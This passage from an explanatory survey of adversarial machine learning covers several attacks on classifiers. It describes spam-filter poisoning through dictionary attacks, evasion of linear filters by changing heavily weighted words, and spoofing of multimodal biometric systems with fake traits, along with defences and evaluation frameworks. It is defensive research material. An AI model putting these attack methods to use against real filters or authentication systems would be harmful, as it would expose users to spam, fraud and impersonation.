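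They also compared different parts of the message in MrJ. A filter given only the headers did almost as well as one given the whole message. A filter given only the body did worst, with an error of about 0.02% when the training data was recent, rising to about 0.1% as the data aged. They tentatively suggested that spammers kept changing the text and appearance of their messages but went on sending them through the same kinds of networks of hijacked computers. If so, Fawcett and Sullivan could both be right, because Fawcett had followed words, which change with each campaign, while many of the rules Sullivan used were based on how a message was put together.

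### Why mixing old and new mail made the filter worse

Fresh examples of one class are often easier to get than fresh examples of the other. A spam trap supplies new spam every day, but users may not want to hand over their new legitimate mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack therefore tried replacing only one class with newer messages. On MrX, this made the filter considerably worse than using old messages for both classes. They had expected it to help because it lowers the average age of the training data.

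A filter trained on old legitimate mail and new spam caught practically all the spam but blocked a large share of the legitimate messages, because it had learned to tell new messages from old ones. If all the legitimate training mail is from 2006 and all the spam is from 2007, the string "2007" occurs almost only in spam, so it gets a large positive weight. Every message that arrives in use also contains "2007", so legitimate messages get higher spam scores too. Training on old spam and new legitimate mail has the opposite effect, and recent dates make spam look legitimate.

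Removing the headers, which contain most of the dates, eliminated this effect but raised the overall error about tenfold. Removing only the explicit dates made no measurable difference. To find the remaining clues, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained the filter to separate new messages from old ones and looked at the features it relied on most. These included the offset for daylight saving time, the names and software versions of mail servers, message identifiers that the sending program derived from the clock, and the dates that mail programs insert above a quoted reply.

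After they deleted these clues from MrX, mixed training data worked much better. Training on old spam and new legitimate mail worked nearly as well as training on new mail of both classes. The results on MrJ were less encouraging, because over much of the period the same combination did worse than old mail of both classes. They suspected that some clues remained, such as spam about a recent news event, and doubted that anyone could remove them all.

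Adding recent attacks to an old corpus can produce misleading test results, because the new malicious samples will differ from the old legitimate ones in age as well as content. A classifier can score well on held-out data from the same mixture by learning to tell new samples from old ones.

### Retraining and the delay before labels arrive

Regular retraining on both classes avoids much of this problem. Martins da Cruz and Cormack added new messages to MrJ's training data and kept the old ones. Overall error was lowest when they updated both classes. Updating only one class gave fewer mistakes on that class and more on the other.

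The TREC 2006 filtering competition gives some idea of how well retraining can work (Cormack, 2007). In the main test, each filter classified messages in order and received the correct label immediately after each decision. The best and median filters both did better than those of the year before, though the new message collections were no harder than the old ones. Cormack concluded that spammers had not defeated filters based on content. A year later, however, Zdziarski wrote that new techniques had left many adaptive filters helpless. He was describing products in daily use, many with rules for splitting up text that had not changed for years, while several of the TREC filters used newly developed methods.

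Real users don't label every message immediately, so a second test at TREC withheld each label until the filter had classified roughly 1,000 more messages. In one of the two private collections, this delay amounted to a little over four days of mail. The error (again 1 − AUC) of OSBF-Lua, which Cormack thought had the edge in most tests, rose from 0.036% to 0.065% on that collection and from 0.13% to 0.37% on the other. Most other filters also got worse, although two did slightly better with the delay on the first collection. Part of the increase probably comes from the start of the test, when the filters had to classify many messages before receiving any labels.

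A short delay in labelling lets more spam through when spammers change their messages often. Suppose a new wording always gets past the filter until labels arrive d days later, retraining then blocks it completely, and the spammer changes wording every k days. If k is larger than d, a share d/k of that spammer's messages gets through. With a delay of one day, this is 10% if the wording changes every ten days and 50% if it changes every two. Faster labelling reduces this share but cannot bring it to zero, because somebody has to receive a message before anyone can label it.

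### Attacks on the retraining data

Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) considered an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week on all the mail its members receive. Their attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, so at the next retraining the filter begins to treat those words as signs of spam.

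SpamBayes starts from nearly the same formula as Graham's filter, but doesn't double the count for legitimate mail. Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each class, and a word occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its spam probability p is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, so it is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages. Its p rises to about 0.68, which makes it evidence of spam. Attack messages that each contain a whole dictionary raise p for tens of thousands of words at once.

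Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on real mail from the TREC 2005 collection. They started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages containing the 90,000 most frequent words from an archive of online discussions. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack would be easier to notice than the number of messages suggests, because each one was very long. About 200 of them contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

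In Nelson and colleagues' experiment, a single sender who controlled 1% of the training messages could cause this kind of harm, which Stern and colleagues had thought would require most of the big spammers to cooperate. Unlike good word insertion, the attack works even if the filter blocks every message that contains the added words.

An attacker can also try to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the message is likely to include. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

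They tested two defences. One adjusts the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" after each retraining. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during a dictionary attack, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail. The other defence tests each new message before accepting it for training. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares how many legitimate messages in a fixed set they classify correctly. Each kind of dictionary message reduced that number by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two perfectly in a small trial. This defence did not detect attacks aimed at a single message, because they do little harm to mail that has already arrived and the message they are meant to block is not yet there to test.

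## Biometric systems designed without any fake traits, 2002 to 2014

Unlike spam corpora, which contained attempts to evade older filters, the data behind most biometric verification systems contained no evasion attempts. Designers used only data from genuine users and zero-effort impostors, who present their own traits. They continued to do so long after researchers had got artificial fingers past commercial sensors.

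### Why designers left fakes out

Designers left out fake traits mainly because impostor scores took less work to obtain. To get genuine scores, a designer has to recruit volunteers and record each of them at least twice. The same recordings also provide the impostor scores, because the designer can compare each person's sample with everybody else's reference. With one comparison for each pairing, N people give N genuine scores and N(N − 1) impostor scores. One widely used set of scores covers 517 people, so for each matcher (the program that compares two samples) it has 517 genuine scores and 517 × 516 = 266,772 impostor scores.

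Collections of fake traits stayed small because somebody had to make a separate fake for each person and each technique, then present it to the sensor. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) used a set of face masks that covered 17 people and a set of printed photographs that covered 50. Their largest fingerprint set covered 142 people, with 20 fake images of each, but all the fakes were made from one material. Four other fingerprint sets covered 80 people each, with three fake images per person.

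Designers could not always use existing fakes. To find out how a fake scores, they need to know whose trait it copies and have a genuine reference from that person. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues complained that the public fingerprint collections did not record whose finger each fake copied. Researchers could use these collections to train a program to tell fake fingers from real ones, but not to measure how well a fake matched the finger it copied. Akhtar and colleagues also knew of no public data with fakes for a system that checks more than one trait.

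The way researchers had divided the work made the gap easy to overlook. According to *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2014), researchers working on verification built classifiers to separate genuine users from zero-effort impostors, while those working on spoofing built classifiers to separate real traits from fake ones. Each group tested its classifier on its own data. But a verification system in use can receive genuine users, zero-effort impostors and spoofs. Chingovska and colleagues pointed out that it still needs only two outputs, accept and reject, because it has to reject both zero-effort impostors and spoofs.

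The standard testing advice did not cover spoofing either. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) set out how to measure error rates and processing speed. It defined an impostor claim as one where the user falsely claims to be someone else, which leads to a comparison with a non-matching reference. This definition fits a zero-effort impostor well but a spoof less well, because a spoof is meant to match the reference. The guide listed vulnerability and security among the kinds of testing that it left out but that were "possibly more important". Other groups were still working out methods for those tests.

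### Artificial fingers and commercial sensors

In the same year, *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) showed how much an ordinary false acceptance rate could leave unmeasured. The researchers presented gelatin fingers to 11 fingerprint devices with optical or capacitive sensors. Some of the fakes were copies of the researchers' own fingers, and others were copies of prints left on glass. All 11 devices accepted the fakes, in about two-thirds to 100% of attempts.

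These rates come from devices of that time and from fakes made by people who had practised, so they don't indicate how often a casual attacker would succeed. Inventors had already proposed, in patents, ways to check that a finger was alive. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, manufacturers usually did not mention whether their products included such checks.

### Why two traits seemed safer than one

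One common defense against spoofing was to check two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. These systems are called multimodal, and combining the results for the two traits is called fusion. Fusion was also useful when there were no attackers. NIST, the US standards institute, found that combining the scores of one fingerprint and a face generally cut false rejections by 50% to 90%, compared with using the stronger of the two alone.

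Many people believed that fusion also protected against spoofing, since an attacker would have to fake both traits. For example, if an attacker's fake face and fake finger each work half of the time, independently of each other, both will work in only a quarter of attempts. Akhtar and colleagues noted that this belief came from intuition, reinforced by the higher accuracy of multimodal systems, and had no theoretical or experimental support.

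The belief is correct for a system that accepts a person only if the face matcher and the fingerprint matcher both accept. Such a system rejects more genuine users, though, because either matcher can reject them. If each matcher independently accepts 95% of genuine attempts, both accept only about 90%. A designer can reduce this loss by combining the two scores and making a single decision. A strong match on one trait can then make up for a weak match on the other, which can let in a genuine user with a cut finger, but also an impostor with a good fake finger.

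### How likelihood ratio fusion goes wrong

Likelihood ratio fusion is a widely used way of combining the scores. For each trait, the designer estimates from training data how common each score is among genuine users and among impostors. The estimates take the form of probability densities, which are high where scores cluster and low where they are rare. (A density is not a probability and can be larger than 1.) If the two scores are independent once the class is known, the system multiplies one ratio for each trait:

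L = [p(finger score | genuine) / p(finger score | impostor)] × [p(face score | genuine) / p(face score | impostor)]

The likelihood ratio rule accepts the claim if the ratio L reaches a threshold t. A ratio above 1 supports the claim. If the designer knows the densities exactly, no other rule gives fewer false rejections at the same false acceptance rate.

Take an impostor who presents a fake fingerprint together with his own face. The fingerprint score is high. Its density is 2.0 among genuine users but only 0.01 among the impostors in the training data, so the ratio is 200. His face is a poor match, with a ratio of 0.05, which means that such a score is 20 times as typical of impostors as of genuine users. The product is

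200 × 0.05 = 10

If the threshold is 5, the system accepts him. It would reject him only if the ratio for his face were below 0.025, about half what it is now.

The mistake lies in the density of 0.01. It is accurate for the impostors in the training data, because the fingers of two different people hardly ever match so well. In use, however, some impostors will bring fakes, and high fingerprint scores are just what a good fake produces. Suppose that one impostor in 100 presents a fake fingerprint that scores exactly like the real one. The density among impostors is then

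0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.0 ≈ 0.03

The fingerprint ratio falls from 200 to about 67, the product falls to about 3.3, and the system rejects him. Leaving out a few attacks was enough to change the decision.

Recording more zero-effort impostors would not correct the error, just as collecting more old spam would not have prepared a filter for the new style. In practice, the designer has very few impostor scores in this region and relies on a smooth curve fitted mostly to much lower scores, so the ratio of 200 may depend a good deal on the shape of the curve.

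The arithmetic resembles that of the linear spam filter. In logarithms, the fingerprint adds 5.3 and the face subtracts 3.0, so the total of 2.3 is above the threshold of 1.6. A single score is enough to decide the result here, whereas spammers often needed dozens of good words.

### The first experiments with simulated fakes

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, tested whether an attacker really needed to fake both traits. They did not make any fakes. They assumed that a successful fake has the same distribution of matching scores as the real trait:

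p(score | fake) = p(score | genuine)

Under this assumption, a researcher can simulate a spoof with existing data. An impostor's record consists of a low face score and a low fingerprint score. Replacing one of them with a genuine user's score gives the record of an impostor who has faked that trait perfectly. In the experiments, the false acceptance rate rose dramatically for both likelihood ratio fusion and a weighted sum of the two scores. Rodrigues and colleagues also proposed two fusion rules that take attacks into account.

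Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) give detailed figures in a companion paper, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* ("A New Robust Approach to Biometric Fusion"). They observed that designers normally train fusion rules only on impostors who do not spoof. They created "virtual" users by pairing fingerprints from one public database with faces from another, then trained on 40 of these users and tested on the other 60. They repeated the procedure ten times with new random pairings and averaged the results.

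They first set each rule's threshold on good-quality samples without any spoofing. Keeping that threshold, they then gave each impostor the impersonated person's genuine face score and the impostor's own fingerprint score. Likelihood ratio fusion accepted 42.99% of these impostors at the threshold where it had accepted 0.1% of ordinary ones. The weighted sum also performed much worse.

Likelihood ratio fusion and the weighted sum were the most accurate of the rules compared on ordinary impostors, but a fake face harmed likelihood ratio fusion the most. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy spam filter had shown the same pattern. In both cases, the method that made the best use of the training data also relied most heavily on features that were reliable only because nobody in those data had faked them.

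Virtual users combine one person's face with another person's fingerprint, so Ling and colleagues repeated the comparison on scores published by NIST, where both traits come from the same person. They simulated fake fingerprints as well as fake faces. The two ordinary rules again did worse under attack than the rules designed to account for spoofing.

In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) again studied a system combining face and fingerprint recognition, and found that false acceptances rose sharply when an attacker faked either trait. They added that a multimodal system has more points to attack than a system with one sensor, and that the attacker can choose the easiest.

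*Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters* (Johnson, Tan and Schuckers, 2010) studied systems that combine three traits: face, iris and fingerprint. It proposed a general method for assessing a system when an attacker fakes some of the traits but not all. Two traits allow two partial attacks, but three allow six, since the attacker can fake any one trait or any pair. The false acceptance rate for zero-effort impostors covers none of these cases. Like the earlier studies, this one assumed that a fake scores as well as the real trait.

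### The experiment on 517 people

Biggio and colleagues used the same approach in 2014 to show how a designer could check a multimodal system before deploying it. Using the NIST set of 517 people, they combined the scores of one face matcher with those of a fingerprint matcher for the left index finger. They trained a likelihood ratio rule on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. To estimate the densities, they fitted separate gamma distributions to the genuine and impostor scores of each trait.

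The training data contained only genuine users and zero-effort impostors. In the test data, every impostor had a perfect fake of one trait, simulated by replacing the impostor's score with that of a targeted user picked at random from the genuine records. One test used fake faces and the other used fake fingerprints.

The simulated attacker needs to know whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but not how it combines the scores. The attacker also gets no feedback from failed attempts. The best attacks on spam filters, by comparison, had required thousands of test messages.

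Biggio and colleagues chose a threshold suited to a fairly high-security application, at which the system accepts 90% of genuine attempts and 0.1% of zero-effort impostors. The table gives the share of impostors the system accepts at this threshold.

| What the impostor presents | Impostors accepted | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Own face and own fingerprint | 0.1% | 1 |
| Perfect copy of the target's face, own fingerprint | about 10% | 100 |
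| Own face, perfect copy of the target's fingerprint | about 70% | 700 |

The genuine acceptance rate stays at 90% throughout because the attack does not affect genuine users. At this threshold, an impostor with a perfect copy of a user's finger but the wrong face is accepted 70% of the time, only about 20 percentage points less than the genuine user.

All these figures assume that the replica scores exactly like the real trait. Nobody tested this by holding a photograph up to a camera or pressing an artificial finger on a sensor. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption might be too pessimistic, and later measurements on actual fakes confirmed that it usually is. The 10% and 70% are best understood as worst-case results rather than forecasts.

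The experiment was also small in that its simulated fakes reused the scores of only about 103 genuine attempts, a fifth of the 517. With so few people, a difference of a few percentage points would mean little, but chance in who was chosen could hardly explain a rise from 0.1% to 70%.

### Why the fake fingerprint did more damage

Akhtar and colleagues ran related simulations on the same NIST scores and explained the difference between the two traits. The face matchers in this set are less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, and their genuine and impostor scores overlap more. Faking the fingerprint therefore leaves only a weaker face matcher to detect the impostor, while faking the face leaves the more accurate fingerprint matcher.

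The densities lead to the same conclusion. If genuine and impostor scores overlap heavily, even a very good score is only a few times as common among genuine users as among impostors, but if they hardly overlap, a good score can be hundreds or thousands of times as common. Likelihood ratio fusion therefore gives the more accurate matcher more influence, which is sensible against ordinary impostors but also makes that matcher more rewarding to deceive.

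A fake face may not always be the smaller threat. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, a perfect fake face raised false acceptances from 0.1% to about 43%, compared with 10% here. The two experiments used different matchers and different people, so the damage from faking a given trait has to be measured for each system.

A fusion rule might also do badly because the designer estimated the densities from too few people, or from people unlike those in the test. Akhtar and colleagues ruled this out by using the same scores for training and testing. They tried all four combinations of two face matchers and two index fingers, with thresholds that accepted 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of zero-effort impostors. A strong enough fake face still pushed false acceptances above 10% in every system, and fake fingerprints raised them more steeply. The densities fit zero-effort impostors unusually well, and the rule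 failed because the attackers did not behave like them.

### Whether adding a second trait still helps

Biggio and colleagues concluded that the system they tested was no more secure than either of its matchers alone, since an attacker could get past it by faking one trait. Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. If the replicas were perfect, a system that checks only fingerprints, with its threshold set to accept 90% of genuine attempts, would also accept 90% of fake fingerprints. Adding face matching reduced this to about 70%, a much smaller improvement than people had expected.

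A copy of someone's face is useless against a system that checks only fingerprints, but it gave an impostor a 10% chance of getting into the combined system. Adding the second trait therefore made one attack somewhat harder and another possible, as Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju had argued.

Hariri and Shokouhi also found mixed results in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011). They simulated fakes of varying quality and compared several fusion rules with single matchers. Spoofing considerably harmed the combined systems, but they were still generally, though not always, more robust than single matchers.

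Chingovska and colleagues noted that photographs of many people are available online, while copying a fingerprint requires a print that the person has left on something. Adding a face matcher to a system that already checks fingerprints may therefore give attackers an easier trait to copy. The false acceptance rate for zero-effort impostors will probably still improve, so a designer who looks only at that rate will see no reason not to add the face matcher.

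## The mismatch stated and simulated at design time, 2004 to 2017

Some researchers argued that before putting a classifier into use, designers should work out what an attacker would do and produce the attacks missing from the training data themselves.

### Filter and spammer as players in a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, most of all from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it.

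Game theorists normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Computing one is intractable with a realistic number of words, so Dalvi and colleagues mainly analysed a single move by each player. The designer first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The spammer, who knows the filter completely, finds the cheapest changes that would get each blocked message through, and makes them if they cost less than the message is worth. The designer, who knows the spammer's costs, then builds a second filter that accounts for these changes.

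When a message x′ arrives, the second filter considers every original message that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_altered(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message that barely passes as innocent and contains the words a spammer would add first is now rated much more likely to be spam than it was by the first filter.

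Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages of Ling-Spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any attack. After the simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the second filter missed 93. When the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164. The second filter blocked at most one legitimate message.

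These results depend on a spammer who behaves exactly as the designer expects. Suppose the first filter would block a message that the spammer could easily disguise. A rational spammer would never send that message undisguised, so the second filter gives it zero probability of being spam and delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues noted one benefit, that some legitimate messages the first filter had blocked now get through. But a lazy spammer's old messages would get through as well, and none of their reported counts covers that case. Calais Guerra and colleagues later found a similar weakness in a real filter, when the newest SpamAssassin release missed old spam that earlier releases had partly caught.

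Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training mail, but by 2004 this was no longer true of most new spam.

A brief experiment let the game continue, with the spammer studying each new filter and the designer responding. The spammer added the most effective good words, the next filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer switched to others. Once the first words were gone from spam, the following filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran.

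### Spreading weight over more words

A designer can also make evasion harder without predicting particular messages. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed keeping a linear filter's weights as even as possible, so that a spammer has to change more words.

Suppose two filters each add a constant of −4 to the weights of the suspicious words in a message, and pass the message if the total is below 0. One filter gives four words weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gives each of them a weight of 2, so a spam message containing all four totals +4 on both. Disguising the strongest word lowers the first filter's total to −1, and the message passes. To get past the second filter, the spammer has to disguise three words, because disguising one leaves +2 and disguising two leaves 0.

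One of Kolcz and Teo's methods trains several filters, each on a different random selection of the words, and averages their weights. A filter whose selection lacks the strongest word has to learn from weaker ones, so the average depends less on any single word. This may lower accuracy on ordinary mail, because the strongest words in the training set are usually the best evidence. In contrast, Lowd and Meek's earlier maximum entropy filter had a few very large weights, which improved its accuracy but also helped attackers.

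Globerson and Roweis had approached the same problem in 2006 by training a classifier for the worst case in which an adversary deletes some of its features. The best way to spread weight across features depends on the attack. According to *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016), a designer can greatly improve a linear classifier's security by matching the regularizer, the training term that penalises large weights, to the expected kind of evasion. The designer still has to guess which features attackers can easily change.

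### A general model of data under attack

Before Biggio and colleagues published *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, most researchers simulated attacks in whatever way suited one application and one classifier. The paper set out a procedure that any designer could follow, which starts with three descriptions of the attacker.

The attacker may want to get malicious samples accepted, make the system useless to legitimate users, or extract confidential information, such as somebody's stored fingerprint. The attacker may target one particular sample or as many as possible.

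The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and any feedback the classifier gives. Biggio and colleagues advise designers not to count on keeping much of this secret.

The attacker's capability covers whether the attacker can alter the training data, the inputs in use, or both, and how many samples and which features they can change. Practical constraints limit this capability. For example, a spammer can add words freely but cannot remove the sales pitch, and a person with a fake fingerprint changes only the fingerprint score.

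Assuming that the attacker acts rationally, the designer can derive the best attack available within these limits. The next step is to describe the data that would result. Let X stand for the features and Y for the class, and let A be true (T) if an attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) otherwise. Then

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = T) p(A = T | Y) + p(X | Y, A = F) p(A = F | Y)

For malicious samples, p(A = T | Y) is the share that attackers have manipulated. The stationarity assumption now applies only to unmanipulated samples, whose distribution stays as it was in the collected data. A designer who also expects ordinary drift can let that distribution change over time. The earlier invented example of old-style and new-style spam was a mixture of this kind.

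The formula gives a compact way to write both forms of the mismatch. Write M for the malicious class. In biometric verification, the collected data contain no attacks at all:

p_collected(A = T | M) = 0, but p_use(A = T | M) > 0

A spam collection does contain manipulated messages, but their authors aimed them at earlier filters:

p_collected(X | M, A = T) ≠ p_use(X | M, A = T)

The designer of a spam filter cannot separate the two parts of the mixture, because the labels do not record A. In their spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining A to mark only changes aimed at the new filter. All the spam in the corpus then counts as unmanipulated, including messages that spammers had disguised to beat an older filter.

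For each sample in a test set, the designer picks a class at random in the proportions expected in use, decides at random whether the sample is an attack, using the share of attacks assumed for that class, and then draws it from the matching pool. The legitimate and unmanipulated malicious samples come from held-out data, and the attacks can come from any suitable simulation. If 60% of mail is spam and spammers alter a tenth of that spam, a test set of 1,000 messages will contain on average 400 legitimate messages, 540 unaltered spam messages and 60 attacks. Since nobody knows the true share or strength of future attacks, the designer repeats the test with different values. The same steps can produce a training set to simulate attacks on the data a classifier learns from.

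### Reactive and proactive design

Biggio and colleagues contrast reactive and proactive design. In reactive design, the attacker studies the classifier and finds a way past it, and the designer then collects the new attacks and retrains the classifier or adds features. In proactive design, the designer simulates the attacker before deployment, looking for attacks that would work and correcting the classifier until the remaining ones are difficult enough to carry out.

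*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes image spam, a good example of the reactive contest. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into images, where word filters could not read it. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then defeated both by adding random visual noise. Researchers next trained classifiers on visual features that separate spam images from photographs and charts. Image spam later declined, but it is unclear how much these classifiers contributed, because image spam also took more time to make and more bandwidth to send.

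Biggio, Corona and colleagues argue that proactive design delays each step in the contest between attacker and designer, because the attacker has to spend more time and skill finding a weakness the designer overlooked. They do not expect it to end the contest, and they concede that it does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary.

### Eight spam filters under a simulated attack

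For the spam experiment in their framework paper, Biggio and colleagues imagined a designer choosing between two kinds of linear filter, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained the eight models on the first 10,000 messages of the TREC 2007 corpus and tested them on the next 10,000.

Without an attack, all eight performed almost equally well, so an ordinary evaluation would give the designer no reason to choose one over another. Biggio and colleagues then simulated a spammer who knows every weight and can change up to a fixed number of words in each message. The best attack on a linear filter is easy to calculate. The spammer goes through the words starting with the largest weights, ignoring the sign, and disguises each suspicious word in the message and adds each good word it lacks until reaching the limit.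 The researchers applied these changes directly to the lists of ones and zeros that represent the messages, without rewriting any email.

They used the partial area under the ROC curve described earlier, on which a perfect filter scores 0.1. Every model's score fell as the number of changes grew, though at very different speeds. All the scores reached zero between 30 and 50 changes, at which point the filters missed all the spam. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the most robust at every strength of attack, and a designer could choose it without losing any accuracy on unaltered mail.

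The figure of 30 to 50 words applies only to the most knowledgeable spammer possible. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers had to send thousands of test messages before so few words were enough. The ranking of the filters is probably more useful to a designer than exactly when they fail, though the ranking could also change if spammers knew less or attacked in another way.

A third experiment, on network intrusion detection, applied the framework to attacks on training data. Biggio and colleagues trained a detector on 20,000 packets of normal traffic so that it would raise an alarm at anything unusual. They compared two settings, one of which made the detector follow individual training samples more closely. That setting did slightly better on clean data. But when an attacker added samples resembling future intrusions to the training traffic, it did worse than the looser setting once those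 samples made up about 1% of the training set. The looser setting's performance hardly changed until they exceeded 30%. Based on this simulation, a designer would give up a little accuracy for a large gain in security.

### A fusion rule that allows for attacks

A designer can also build the expected attacks into the classifier. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011), in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, used a mixture model of this kind to design classifiers for spam filtering and biometric verification. In the biometric case, they modified likelihood ratio fusion. They had no information about how fakes score, so they assumed that an attack was equally likely to produce any score, which gives a uniform density of 1.0 if scores run from 0 to 1.

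Return to the impostor with the fake fingerprint. His ratios of 2.0 / 0.01 = 200 for the fingerprint and 0.05 for the face gave a product of 10, above the threshold of 5. Now suppose the designer assumes that 10% of impostors present a fake fingerprint. The impostor density becomes

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.109

and the fingerprint ratio falls to 2.0 / 0.109, or about 18. The product is 18.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.92, so the system rejects him.

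The uniform part adds 0.1 to the impostor density at every score, so where the genuine density is 2.0, the fingerprint ratio cannot exceed 2.0 / 0.1 = 20, however rare such scores were among the training impostors. Like Kolcz and Teo's even weights, the rule limits how much a single piece of evidence can count.

The limit can also cause genuine users to be rejected. Suppose a genuine user's fingerprint matches just as well, but her face has a ratio of only 0.1 because of bad light. The old rule gives her a score of 200 × 0.1 = 20 and accepts her, while the new rule gives her about 1.8 and rejects her.

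Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would let her in and still keep the impostor out, but it would also admit other people. For example, an ordinary impostor might have a fingerprint score with a density of 0.5 in both groups, which gives a ratio of 1, and a face ratio of 2. The old rule multiplied these to get 2 and rejected him. With the uniform attack density, his fingerprint ratio falls only to 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91, so his product is about 1.8, which is above the new threshold. Whether the new rule is an improvement depends on how many impostors of each kind the system meets.

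The designer has to guess that proportion. In 2009, Rodrigues and colleagues proposed an extended likelihood ratio rule that assumes perfect replicas and also requires the designer to make similar guesses. In their experiments, they set the share of impostors who attempt a fake at 1%. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, points out that neither this share nor the chance that a fake fails can come from training data.

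### Real fakes compared with perfect replicas

In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) used several sets of actual fake fingerprints and faces to test the assumption that fakes score like perfect replicas. They confirmed that faking one trait can deceive a system that combines two. They also found that the assumption can be too pessimistic, and that relying on it may lead a designer to make the system stricter than necessary.

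Akhtar's experiments of this kind used fingerprint fakes in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, all made with the cooperation of the person copied. One set of fake faces consisted of photographs taken in much the same setting as the system's own images and shown on a laptop screen. Another used personal photographs supplied by 25 volunteers, and a third used printed photographs. He paired faces with fingerprints at random to make twelve combined data sets.

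The trait, the matching program and the method of making the fake all affected how closely a fake's scores resembled genuine ones. The photographs taken in the system's own setting came close to the perfect replica. But Akhtar considered the personal photographs a more realistic attack, because an attacker is more likely to find one online.

In their later meta-analysis, Biggio and colleagues looked for a pattern across these data sets and a set of face masks. They found that the scores of fakes always lay between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users, and described them with the formula

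fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

An α of 1 means a perfect replica, and an α of 0 means a fake that works no better than the impostor's own trait. If a genuine user typically scores 0.8 and an impostor 0.2, a fake with an α of 0.4 scores 0.44. Because some fakes of the same kind work better than others, α varies at random around an average. Biggio and colleagues estimated this average by dividing the distance between the mean fake and impostor scores by the distance between the mean genuine and impostor scores.

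The data sets fell into three groups for each trait.

| Fakes | Average α | Chance that α exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints: alginate, and silicone from a 2009 collection | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprints: gelatin | 0.23 | 12% |
| Fingerprints: latex, and silicone from a 2011 collection | 0.40 | 36% |
| Faces: masks and personal photographs | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photographs | 0.78 | 90% |
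| Faces: photographs taken in the system's own setting | 0.91 | 99% |

The assumption of perfect replicas was furthest from the truth for fingerprints, while good photographs came much closer to it. In the simulation on the NIST scores, fake fingerprints were by far the greater danger. Actual fakes would probably have been much less successful, even though a minority of them scored about as high as real fingers.

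Biggio and colleagues concluded that α depends mainly on how a fake is made and hardly at all on the sensor or matching program. If so, a designer could simulate latex fingers on a new system without making any. But the material alone is not enough to predict the scores, because one of the two silicone collections belongs to the weakest group and the other to the strongest.

### Testing the simulation on new fakes

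Biggio and colleagues tested the model on two collections they had not used to develop it, to see whether it could anticipate unfamiliar attacks. One contained fakes of 500 fingers made from several materials, including some new ones. The other contained videos and printed photographs of 50 people's faces. The average α was 0.32 for the fingerprints and 0.33 for the faces, and neither collection matched any of the known groups exactly.

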